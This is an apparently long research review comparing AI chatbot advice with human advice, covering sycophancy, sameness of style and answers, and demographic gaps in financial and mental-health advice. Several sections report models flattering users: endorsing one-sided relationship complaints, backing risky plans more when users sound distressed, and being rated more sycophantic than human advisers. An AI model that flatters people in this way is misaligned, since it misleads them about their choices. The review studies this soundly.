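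Neither the reply's tone nor whether it was labelled as human or AI significantly affected people's conviction that they were right or their willingness to make amends. A person who agreed as readily as a model would presumably have had a similar effect, so the difference between consulting a model and consulting a person may lie mostly in how often each agrees.

Participants also rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and in the live experiment they were 13% more willing to use the supportive model again. They gave little sign of noticing that it was biased in their favour. According to Cheng and colleagues' preprint, 7% of participants in the supportive condition described the AI as objective or unbiased in their written comments, compared with 8% in the critical condition. The supportive model considered the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies,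 which may help explain the effect. These experiments measured intentions, so they don't show whether agreement changes final decisions.

### Conversations with Claude

Anthropic measured sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, drawn from a million Claude conversations in March and April 2026. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the replies were sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. One example of sycophancy was agreeing that a partner was "definitely gaslighting" the user after hearing only the user's side.

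The judge found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

Anthropic cites pushback as one reason for the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. Users pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and sycophancy was twice as common when they did (18% against 9%). But at those rates, the extra pushback would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a percentage point. Unless pushback has a far stronger effect in conversations about relationships, most of the difference must have another cause, plausibly one-sided accounts of a partner's behaviour.

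The company then trained its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, on invented relationship problems that imitated the ways users push back. To test the new models, it gave them the openings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, presenting the old replies as the new models' own. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell in other areas.

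Many things change between model versions, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't attribute the fall to the new training data alone. The choice of conversations may also have exaggerated the fall. If some were included because Opus 4.6 had been sycophantic in them, the test would be biased against that model, much as the selected Reddit posts are biased towards finding endorsement.

The study doesn't show whether Claude is more sycophantic than a human adviser, because no people answered the same questions. Friends who hear only one side of a quarrel may take that side in more than 25% of cases. The 9% is also not comparable with the 87% endorsement rate on general advice, because endorsing a sensible plan isn't sycophantic and the endorsement rate leaves out replies without a clear stance.

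### Distressed askers

An asker's mood can also affect how strongly a model supports a plan. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 test of six models on three risky plans. The simulated users wanted to quit their jobs to write full time on a side income of about $75 a month, to expand a three-month-old online shop with a loan, or to study and settle abroad without a concrete plan. All of them said they were sure, asked the model to agree, and then asked it to just tell them it would be fine.

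Each user presented the same facts in a single message, over several unemotional messages, or over several messages that expressed burnout, loneliness or desperation. The several unemotional messages control for length, because emotional conversations tend to be longer. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' endorsement averaged 12.2 after the single message, 18.6 after the several unemotional messages and 31.5 after the emotional ones.

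| Model | Unemotional, several messages | Emotional, several messages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |

The rise was statistically significant for every model except Claude Opus 4.8. A second model judge found a similar average rise, 13.9 points compared with the original judge's 12.9. The absolute scores are less certain, because two people who scored a sample of the replies gave them about 24 points more than the original judge did. That difference would put the average reply to a distressed user near the middle of the scale.

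Part of the rise may also come from a change in tone. The score adds up eight items, each rated from 0 to 4, one of which is supportive tone. A reply that went from 0 to 4 on tone alone would gain 12.5 points, almost the whole average effect, even if its recommendation stayed the same. Separate results for each item would show how much of the rise came from weaker warnings about money and risk.

The study tested only three scenarios, so the result may not extend to other decisions, although endorsement rose in all three. It also had no human advisers for comparison, and many friends would be gentler with someone who sounded desperate.

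## Whether models give a narrower range of advice

Models' advice could be narrower than people's in three ways. One model may give the same answer each time someone asks. Different models may give the same advice, so trying another company's chatbot adds little. Or a model may use one style for every kind of problem, for example by reassuring people who need to hear an objection. These can occur separately. A model that always replied gently could still recommend taking some jobs and declining others, and two models could each be consistent while recommending opposite things.

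### One style for every problem

The best evidence on style comes from *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026). The study compared the top-rated comment on each of 1,280 Reddit posts with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. The posts came from 13 forums on subjects such as depression, personal finance, marriage and domestic violence. The researchers counted the forums as 14 contexts because they split the posts from r/AmITheAsshole by whether readers had blamed the writer. The models saw each post but not the forum's name.

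Another model, GPT-5.4-nano, judged every reply on two scales. One ran from challenging to soothing. The other measured how far the reply supported a realistic view of the situation and the person's own choice. Together, the scores place each reply in one of five styles:

- Healer, which supports the person and engages with their choices
- Stoic, which challenges the person constructively
- Technician, which gives neutral, practical help
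- Enabler, which comforts without helping the person think, for example by agreeing blindly
- Doomer, which is harsh and offers no way forward

Styles have no natural order, so a standard deviation can't measure how much they vary. Kumar and colleagues instead calculate an effective number of styles, the exponential of a quantity called entropy:

N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of replies in each style, and the sum runs over the five styles. N is 1 if every reply has the same style and 5 if all five are equally common. If an adviser is a Healer in 90% of replies and a Stoic in 10%, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, so N is about 1.38. The occasional Stoic replies raise N above 1, but much less than if the adviser used each of the two styles half the time, which would make N equal to 2.

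The table shows the share of Healer replies, with the effective number of styles in brackets, for GPT-5.4-nano and two other judges.

| Adviser | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 46.2% (3.87) | 13.8% (4.65) | 14.5% (4.37) |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.8% (1.01) | 78.8% (2.10) | 92.0% (1.42) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% (1.24) | 63.4% (2.82) | 75.3% (2.34) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.3% (1.45) | 55.4% (3.10) | 65.4% (2.78) |

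All three judges found the models less varied than the commenters, but only GPT-5.4-nano found them almost uniform. That judge is also hard to treat as the most reliable. One of the researchers labelled 427 replies by hand, and GPT-5.4-nano gave the same score for 73.1% of them on the soothing-or-challenging scale, but only 46.8% on the other scale. The Healer category also includes more than reassuring replies, since it covers replies with a neutral tone that engage with the person's choices.

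People changed their style more from one context to another than the models did. According to GPT-5.4-nano's classifications, the share of human comments in a style other than Healer ranged from 26% on the domestic violence forum to 93% on posts where readers had blamed the writer. The highest share in any context was 1.1% for GPT-5.1 and 26% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Much of the difference in variety between people and models comes from kinds of human advice that few askers would miss. Enabler and Doomer comments made up 41% of the human replies. If only the three constructive styles count, the effective number of styles falls to 1.95 for people, still above the models' 1.00 to 1.19. The study didn't code recommendations, so it can't show whether the models' reassuring replies recommended the same actions.

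### Whether training can restore variety

Kumar and colleagues partly repaired the narrowing in OLMo-3-7B, a small open model. Its developers had released versions from several stages of training, which helped the researchers locate the cause. The Healer share rose from 26.9% in the version trained only to predict text to 70.2% after training on example replies, then changed less in later stages.

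Training the model to imitate human comments restored the variety, raising the effective number of styles from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, but it lowered the quality of the advice. When the human comment was Stoic, 57% to 68% of the imitations were Doomer replies. In a blind test, 178 people experienced in giving advice ranked the imitation models above the original about a quarter of the time, for both immediate appeal and longer-term help.

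The best of 13 training methods separated style from wording. It first trained the model on model-written replies chosen because their style was closest to the human comment's. It then rewarded replies that another model rated highly for quality. The finished model matched the target style in 40.7% of situations. For Enabler and Doomer comments, the target was the constructive counterpart. The model challenged the writer constructively in 51.0% of cases where a judge considered this important to good advice, and in 6.4% of cases where the judge considered it unnecessary.

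A second group of 159 experienced advisers ranked this model above the original 56.3% of the time for longer-term help and 49.5% of the time for immediate preference. They rated its replies 0.21 points higher for potential harm on a seven-point scale, although the model judges had predicted less harm. The researchers did not follow askers to see which advice served them better, or try the repair on the three large models.

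### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its re-evaluation

The best-known evidence that models repeat themselves and each other comes from a study of open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", rather than advice. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 such requests and collected 50 replies per request from each model. They converted every reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists, giving similar replies a score close to 1.

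Replies from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

These scores are well above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for randomly paired replies, partly because most of those pairs answer different requests. Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity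 of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, pairs of replies to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Part of the effect therefore remains under this stricter comparison, but a high score alone doesn't show that two replies express the same idea.

The re-evaluation also corrects the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two main groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what time was compared to in 2,150 of the original team's replies, and found that 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. Most replies therefore shared one idea, while the rest included many rare alternatives. A different prompt could bring out some of those alternatives. For example, asking newer models to write as a poet who avoids clichés cut the most common idea's share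 of the classifiable replies from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

Neither team has a human comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might choose that metaphor nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that chatbots had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't settle whether models are unusually alike.

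### Models compared with people

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the problem with similarity scores by asking for a single word and counting exact matches. The study gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", to which 95% of the answers were "oak". For 14 categories, Parikh could compare one vote per model with one answer per person. The effective number of answers, calculated like the effective number of styles, was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The two tasks were not identical, because the people were American undergraduates who had listed examples around 2004, and only their first answers counted. Naming an example of a category is also very different from giving someone advice about a job.

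*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares which sentences models and people treat as important in 120 web documents, so it also does not test advice. Eighteen models ranked the sentences, and the human choices were highlights that people had made in the same documents for their own purposes. Corrected for sentence position and length, agreement was 0.093 for the median pair of models and 0.040 for two readers. The smallest models agreed with each other no more than readers did.

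The models all had the same instruction and the readers had none, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The procedure also compared each model's top choices with a random selection of each reader's highlights. Selecting at random from the models' choices too halved the gap in agreement between readers and one pair of leading models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from 0.163 to 0.082. Even so, that pair's original agreement of 0.203 was three-quarters of GPT-5.4's agreement with a second answer of its own (0.272), so on this task a second opinion from a rival company's model was not much more independent than one from the same model.

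Evidence from personal questions is mixed. In Huang, Qin and colleagues' study of Reddit requests for advice, every pair of models favoured almost the same values, while people differed widely. But models can disagree about particular cases. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) presented 1,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole to three models that newer versions have since replaced. GPT-4.1 initially found the writer not at fault in 79% to 85% of posts and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 51% to 52%, so the two must have disagreed on at least a quarter of the posts. These moral verdicts don't show what either model would have advised the writer to do next.

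The four models in van Nuenen's study also differed considerably in how strongly they favoured leaving a partner, but all of them favoured it less than the top comments did, even on posts where most commenters agreed on leaving. Someone who consulted several of these models might still have missed the most common view on the forum.

In one live experiment, the model's recommendations were no narrower than those of human advisers. Maier and colleagues had people discuss a charity donation with a model or a human adviser, and the suggested amounts had a standard deviation of £18.40 for the model and £16.30 for the human advisers. The averages were almost the same (£36.70 and £35.90). They report that the model accommodated each user's perspective, which would make its suggestions vary from user to user. A study that uses the same written scenario every time removes this source of variation.

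### One adviser against many

Comparing one model with many people exaggerates the contrast, because a group's advice can vary even when each member always gives the same advice. Suppose 60 people in 100 would always advise taking a job offer and the other 40 would always advise declining it. The effective number of recommendations is 1.96 for the group but 1 for each person. A model that recommends taking the job in 98% of its replies has an effective number of 1.10, so its advice is much less varied than the group's but slightly more varied than any one member's.

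If every adviser gives the same number of replies, the two sources of variety multiply:

N for the group = N within advisers × N between advisers

N within advisers is the exponential of the advisers' average entropy. In the example, all of the group's variety comes from differences between advisers (1 × 1.96), so the group's 1.96 being higher than the model's 1.10 doesn't show that people are more flexible than the model.

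The same problem affects the comparison of styles. Kumar and colleagues compared comments by many people with one model at a time, so their human figure of 3.87 includes differences between gentle and blunt commenters. Such differences may even explain why the style of human comments changes from one forum to another, because the people who reply on a domestic violence forum might be gentle everywhere.

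One fair comparison takes one reply from each of many models and many people. Parikh's count of one vote per model does this, although many of the models come from the same few companies, so they are not fully independent. Another compares one model with one person across the same range of problems. To test whether models adapt their style less than people do, a researcher could ask each of 50 people to advise on all 14 kinds of situation, calculate an effective number for each person, and compare the average with each model's number.

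Comparing how often a model and a person repeat themselves on a single problem is harder because people remember what they said. Leaving time between the two answers helps. Abdel Haq and colleagues did this in their life-story study and estimated that GPT-5.4's choices were much less random than people's. A model may therefore repeat itself more than one person does, though the study didn't ask for advice.

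### When millions consult the same few advisers

Comparing one model with many people can be the right way to study the effect on a whole population, because when people all consult the same chatbot instead of their own friends, one adviser replaces many. The chatbot's lack of variety then matters even if each friend was just as predictable.

Second opinions also become less useful. If 40% of people would advise declining the job, someone who asks three people at random has a 78% chance of hearing that advice at least once. With three chatbots that each say "take it" 98% of the time, the chance is 6%. Parikh similarly concludes from the one-word answers that asking three assistants means sampling from nearly the same set of answers. A chatbot that leaned the other way would restore the disagreement, so the value of a second chatbot depends on whether models differ on the decision.

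When many people get the same advice, it can also be worse for the group than its accuracy in single cases suggests. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that collective decisions can get worse when many decision-makers adopt one algorithm, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any of them alone. Career advice has the added problem of competition for jobs, so recommending a particular trade may help the first few people who follow the advice but not the thousands who follow it later.

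*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that when agents running on OpenAI models chose for people, they reduced the variety of the choices in ways that depended on whether the agents were personalised. In its second study, generic agents made choices that were less distinctive but more diverse than people's own, while personalised agents did the reverse. Advice would presumably have a weaker effect than an agent's choice, which doesn't need the person's agreement.

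Less variety can be an improvement. If most friends would give someone in an abusive relationship dangerous advice, a model that consistently gave safe advice would be better. But when many people depend on a few models, one update can change the advice many of them get at once. Parikh compared two DeepSeek releases built on the same base model, v3-0324 and v3.2, and found that their most common answers differed in 40 of 96 categories. A comparable change in a popular chatbot's advice about job offers would reach all its users together, whereas friends rarely all change their advice at the same time.

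## Whether the advice changes with who is asking

A model may give nearly the same recommendation each time it reads the same scenario, but real askers write different messages, which often reveal their income, gender or occupation. Opposite gaps between AI and human advice can cancel out when averaged across groups of askers, just as they can across kinds of decision. The table shows an invented example in which people with low and high incomes ask about the same job offer, and how often each adviser recommends taking it.

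| Asker | People | Model | Model minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| High income | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 0 |

With equally large groups, the average gap is zero, but subtracting one group's gap from the other's reveals the problem:

(80 − 70) − (40 − 50) = 20 points

As with sycophancy, the subtraction removes the 20-point difference between the groups in the advice people give, which arises perhaps because moving is riskier for someone without savings. Without human answers, a researcher can show that a model's advice depends on who is asking, but not that it does so more than a friend's advice would.

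### Having a child, marrying and getting an education

Ngangoue, Schotter and Wang (2026), in *Life's Big Decisions in the Age of AI*, studied ChatGPT's advice on major personal decisions, including having a child, getting married and getting an education. They start from the fact that people tend to know others like themselves. Someone from a family where nobody went to university may have few friends who went, and those friends may recommend what they did themselves. Asking around would then reinforce the group's usual choice. A chatbot is outside the asker's circle, so it could broaden the advice they get.

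To test whether ChatGPT's advice changes with who is asking, the researchers varied the socioeconomic backgrounds that the prompt gave to the asker and the adviser. ChatGPT tended to confirm the established choices of low-income groups and to encourage high-income groups to reconsider theirs. Even when it recommended the same option to different people, it gave them different reasons.

On this evidence, ChatGPT broadens advice mainly for high-income askers. Suppose an asker has three friends, and each independently has an 80% chance of recommending what people in their circle usually do. The asker has a 49% chance of hearing at least one other recommendation. Adding a chatbot that also recommends the usual choice 80% of the time raises this to 59%. Adding one that recommends it only 30% of the time raises it to 85%. If friends' advice is as uniform as Ngangoue and colleagues suppose, low-income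 askers are closer to the 59% case and high-income askers to the 85% case.

But Danziger and colleagues found that people's advice can be more idealistic than their choices, so a low-income asker's friends might recommend university more often than people in their circle attend it. A chatbot that recommended the group's usual choice would then narrow the advice the asker heard. Ngangoue and colleagues used each group's established choices as their benchmark, so their result can't rule this out.

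A model could also produce this pattern by giving everyone the same advice. Suppose people in one group usually start work after school and people in the other usually go to university. A model that told everyone to start work would confirm the first group's choice and question the second's. Comparing how often each group was advised to take each option would show whether the recommendations differed. The different justifications are clearer evidence that ChatGPT responded to the backgrounds in the prompt.

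Varying the adviser's background can imitate a friend from the asker's own circle or someone from outside it. The imitation may be only partial, as it was when van Nuenen prompted models to reply like a forum's commenters. A direct test would recruit real people from both backgrounds and have each advise both kinds of asker.

Confirming the usual choice of low-income askers does not necessarily harm them. That choice may reflect constraints that an adviser should take seriously, such as the cost of three years without a wage. But if a chatbot gives only wealthier askers a reason to reconsider, it could influence big decisions differently across social classes.

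### Prompts from a thousand people

People asking for advice also differ in what they choose to write, which researchers miss when they write the asker's background into a prompt themselves. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) therefore had 1,000 American adults write their own prompts. Each respondent described their finances, asked for advice on spending and saving, and asked for advice on investing. The researchers kept 952 people's prompts after screening out AI-generated and overly vague answers.

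Choosing how much to save is less dramatic than leaving a partner, but small differences add up over decades. To measure this, Choukhmane and colleagues simulated 1,000 lives from the age of 22 to 90 at most. Each simulated year has five steps:

1. The simulated person starts with an age, an income, an employment status and some savings.
2. The software picks a prompt by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and swaps in the simulated person's figures. One respondent, aged 25 and earning about $75,000, wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings. In the simulation, the same words come from a 26-year-old earning $68,810.
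3. GPT-5.2 replies in 200 words or fewer, with no memory of earlier years.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest.
5. Random pay changes, job losses and market returns determine where the person starts the next year.

The researchers compared the results with respondents' own finances and with life cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save. Under this theory, people should build up a reserve, invest in a broad range of shares, and hold a smaller proportion of shares later in life. One-third of the respondents held no shares, and shares made up about 30% of the average respondent's wealth. Following GPT-5.2's advice once would raise the proportion of people who own shares by 5 to 10 percentage points. In the simulated lives, where people followed the advice every year, nearly everyone came to own shares. More than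 20% of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000, while virtually all the simulated people had more than that by age 30.

The advice still didn't match the theory. When a simulated job loss cut income by about half, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar percentage, even to people with ample savings. It also relied on rules of thumb. More than 98% of the retirement withdrawals it recommended were at or below 4% of the person's assets, which matches a rule that human financial advisers commonly use. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice on average.

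These comparisons are between the AI's advice and what people do, not what they would advise. In an article from Stanford's business school, de Silva calls the AI's guidance better than the way many people make decisions. That may be true even if the guidance is no better than a friend's advice. A researcher could test this by showing the same 952 sets of prompts to other respondents and asking how much each writer should save and invest.

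### Different prompts or different replies

Choukhmane and colleagues then repeated the simulation with prompts from one group of respondents at a time. Pay, job losses and market returns were identical in every run, so any difference had to come from the prompts and the replies to them.

- Prompts from people who got at least one of five financial-literacy questions wrong led to $46,000 less wealth at 60 than prompts from people who got them all right.
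- Prompts from people who had not used AI for financial advice led to $100,000 less than prompts from people who had.
- Prompts from women led to $60,000 less than prompts from men.

The gap by AI experience came almost entirely from lower recommended saving. The gender gap came mainly from investment, since GPT-5.2 recommended holding an average of 2.94 percentage points less in shares when responding to women's prompts. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a study by Foltyn and Olsson that found that this gap averaged 1.8 points across 33 models.

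A gap between the advice men and women receive can have two sources. Men and women may write different prompts, which Choukhmane and colleagues call demand, or the model may reply differently to the same prompt because of the writer's gender, which they call supply. In their survey, men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, while women wrote more about debt and safe places to keep money. An adviser who respected those interests would give the two groups different advice without considering gender.

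To separate the two sources, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then fitted a regression:

change in share of wealth in diversified funds = D × (a woman wrote the prompt) + S × (the label says "woman") + group average + noise

The funds here are diversified share funds, and the group average allows for age, income and employment. D measures the effect of what women write, whatever the label, and S measures the effect of the label on identical text. The estimates were −0.96 points for D and −0.54 for S. The regression adds the two effects, which gives these differences from a man's prompt with a man's label:

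| Writer | Labelled "I am a man" | Labelled "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0 | −0.54 |
| Woman | −0.96 | −1.50 |

About two-thirds of the combined 1.50 points therefore comes from different prompts and one-third from the label. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.15, so the label's share could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

The fractions also can't be used to divide up the 2.94-point gap or the $60,000, because they describe one year's advice and those figures accumulate over a working life. The experiment measures the response to an explicit statement of gender, which most respondents didn't make. If a chatbot instead inferred gender from the writing or had it stored from earlier conversations, the effect could be larger or smaller.

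The gender label had no effect on recommended holdings of riskier assets, such as single companies' shares and crypto. The whole gender gap in those holdings came from the prompts. Race labels also made no clear difference. The estimate for a "Black" label was 0.03 points with a standard error of 0.18, which rules out an effect as large as the one for gender but not a smaller one.

A label effect of half a point is too small for any one person to notice. When the researchers sent the same prompt five times, the recommended proportion of shares varied by chance alone, with a median standard deviation of 6.5 points. A woman who compared her reply with her brother's would mostly see that random variation. The effect matters because it recurs in the same direction across many women and many years.

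It is harder to say whether the label effect distinguishes models from people. Choukhmane and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human financial advisers also gave men and women different advice, partly because male and female clients behaved differently and partly because advisers treated them differently. Comparing the size of the effect would require people to give advice on the same randomly labelled prompts. If their S were also −0.54, the model would be reproducing a human pattern.

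Gender labels can also affect career advice. *ChatGPT advised women to ask lower salaries than men* (Andrei, 2025) describes tests in which ChatGPT advised women to seek lower pay than men with identical qualifications. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Private-bank advisers and models with the same clients

One finance study, *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), directly compares AI with human advisers. In the study, 190 private-bank advisers in Western Europe read up to ten descriptions of fictional wealthy clients, covering their age, gender, wealth, income, investment experience and way of life. For each client, they recommended one of seven portfolios, from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest). The researchers later gave the same client descriptions and questions to ChatGPT and Gemini.

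The human advisers' average recommendation was 3.68. Every version of the models recommended safer portfolios, by 0.19 to 1.15 steps. This is consistent with Choukhmane and colleagues' finding that a model recommends more shares than people hold, because the comparison groups differ. A model can recommend more risk than ordinary savers take and still recommend less than private bankers do, whose own portfolios were heavy in shares.

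The gap also varied around the average, depending on how risky a portfolio the advisers thought suitable, because the models used a narrower range of the scale than the advisers did. As an invented example, suppose a model's recommendation is 0.9 plus 0.7 times the advisers'. A client whom the advisers would put in portfolio 2 gets 2.3 from the model, slightly riskier. A client whom they would put in portfolio 6 gets 5.1, almost a full step safer, so if the advisers are right, the model's advice is least suitable for clients who should take the most risk.

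Part of the gap may come from timing. The advisers answered in late 2019 and early 2020, when European interest rates were around or below zero and safe investments paid almost nothing. The models answered years later, after rates had risen, when human advisers might also have chosen safer portfolios.

Baeckström and Matkovskyy tested prompts with and without a human adviser's personal details and investments. When the prompt included them, Gemini's recommendations reflected the adviser's own taste for risk, especially for the riskiest portfolios. This effect almost disappeared when the details were left out, and ChatGPT showed almost no such effect with either version. The study didn't vary one fact about a client while holding the rest constant, so it can't show whether the same person would get different advice as a man or a woman.

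The human advisers also projected their own tastes onto the fictional clients, as those who held more shares themselves were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios. The advice a client gets from a person therefore depends partly on who the adviser is. This source of variation is largely absent with a chatbot, because an ordinary user doesn't give it an adviser's portfolio.

Removing the adviser's details brought ChatGPT's advice closer to that of the human advisers but made Gemini's even more cautious. A company that deletes personal information to make its model neutral could therefore move the advice in either direction.

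### Clinicians, caregivers and patients

The relationship between the person asking and the person with the problem can also matter. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice of 41 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 19 mental-health cases. Each case had three versions, written as if by a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, or the patient. The versions were meant to match in symptoms, severity and duration. Each prompt ended with either an open question about what the model would recommend or a yes/no question about one type of treatment, such as medication. Running every prompt three times produced 35,055 replies.

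The models advised consulting a professional in 66% of replies to clinicians and 95% of replies to caregivers and patients. All 41 models followed this pattern, but to very different degrees. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 18% for clinicians to 86% for patients, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely changed, from 93% to 94%. The exact rates are uncertain because a model judged the replies, and even the human coders who checked its judgments agreed only 77% of the time on this question.

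The treatments mentioned in the replies also changed. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder, and its place in the replies depended on both who asked and what they asked.

| Asker | Recommended after the open question | Recommended after a question about medication |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 92% | 91% |
| Caregiver | 36% | 83% |
| Patient | 18% | 79% |

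When asked an open question, 25 of the 41 models recommended the drug in all three replies to the clinician and in none of the three replies to the patient. A failure to recognise the disorder can't explain most of the gap, because the models could usually identify the drug when a patient asked about medication. They mostly didn't mention it to patients who hadn't asked. Replies that mentioned the drug to patients or caregivers usually referred them to a prescriber and almost never gave a dose.

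A patient can close much of this gap by asking about medication directly, but specific questions also produce weaker suggestions. Flathers and colleagues had 29 of the models rate many treatments as first choices for the same cases. Of the 777 treatments that came up regularly after specific questions, 136 had a negative average rating, compared with 8 of 239 after the open question. Many of these were second-line treatments that models recommended only under certain conditions, such as after another drug had failed.

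The versions differed in how they were written as well as in who was asking. Clinicians wrote clipped medical notes that named the diagnosis, caregivers wrote plain prose, and patients wrote hurried messages with spelling mistakes. Caregivers and patients are both laypeople, yet when the question was open, the drug came up twice as often in replies to caregivers. That difference could come from the spelling as easily as from the asker's relationship to the patient. Adding "I am her doctor" or "I am her husband" at random to identical text would separate role from style, much as the gender labels separated the reply from the prompt.

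Flathers and colleagues had no human advisers for comparison. A psychiatrist would presumably also discuss doses with a colleague and suggest an appointment to a stranger. For the job offer, a researcher could write the same facts as a message from the person with the offer, from that person's partner and from a career coach, then give all three versions to both models and people. A model might suggest negotiating a later start date to the coach but not to the person with the offer, who is the only one who can negotiate it.

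## Whether different advice leads to different decisions

A model's advice could differ from a friend's without changing what anyone does, because people can ignore both. Settling this takes the randomised trial described earlier, with a model group, a human-adviser group and a no-advice group. In an invented version for the job offer, suppose these shares of people take the job:

| No adviser | Human adviser | Model |
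|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 60% |

Talking to the model raises the share by 10 points, and talking to a person raises it by almost as much. A researcher who compared the model only with no advice might credit it with an effect that most advisers have. The no-advice group is still needed to show whether either kind of advice has any effect, because comparing the model with people shows only that their effects are similar.

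Asking people whether they followed the advice does not show whether it changed their decisions. If the model recommended the job to everyone, 60% could truthfully say they had followed its advice, even though half would have taken the job anyway.

### A donation decision with all three groups

Maier and colleagues ran a trial in which they entered online participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would keep and how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some participants first discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest got no advice. The researchers truthfully told people which kind of adviser they had.

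| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Person | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out effects that would matter. The reported test results imply that people advised by the model could plausibly have given anywhere from about £8 less to £3 more than people advised by a person, and from about £10 less to £1 more than people given no advice. The trial is therefore moderate evidence that the model's advice affects giving no differently from a person's, and weak evidence that it has no effect compared with no advice.

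On seven-point scales, participants rated the model as more rational (5.82 against 4.45) and more trustworthy (5.64 against 4.35) than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic (5.68 against 4.81). The chat logs support the sycophancy ratings. The model also wrote about eight times as many words per conversation as the human advisers.

One reason these differences had little effect is that most people barely changed the amount they planned to give. Participants with an adviser named a provisional amount before the chat, and that amount accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave. Another reason is that the advice was similar. The model suggested £36.70 on average and human advisers suggested £35.90. These averages cover only 142 of the 294 conversations, because the model named an amount in 64% of its chats and people did so in 33% of theirs. The trial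 therefore tested whether people act differently when similar advice comes from a model, but it couldn't test what happens when the advice itself differs.

The two averages were close only when the model chatted with participants. When Maier and colleagues gave the model the donation decision without a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 replies, whether they asked it to act as the participant or as the adviser. A single-message test would therefore have shown a gap of about £60 between the model and the human advisers, but in live chats the gap was less than £1. Maier and colleagues think the model moved towards each participant's own view, while the human advisers resembled the participants from the start because they came from the same pool. Most comparisons of recommendations use a single message and reply, so some of the gaps they report may also shrink once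 the asker responds.

Only 64% of people in the human group believed that their adviser was human, although the researchers had promised them that it was. The rest may have reacted as if they were talking to a chatbot, which would hide any effect of knowing that advice comes from a person. The donation results were the same among those who believed they had a human adviser, but that check uses fewer people, and the believers may have had livelier advisers than the doubters.

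A donation resembles a life decision in that it has no correct answer, it sets the decider's interests against other people's, and the winner's choice involved real money. But the participants were dividing a prize they would probably never receive, after a chat of four or five minutes with a stranger or a model. Someone with a job offer may think about it for weeks, ask several people and learn facts that settle the matter, such as what rent costs in the new city. Advice could affect that decision more, because the person has more to learn, or less, because no single conversation matters much. The result is therefore weak evidence about major decisions.

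### What people say they followed

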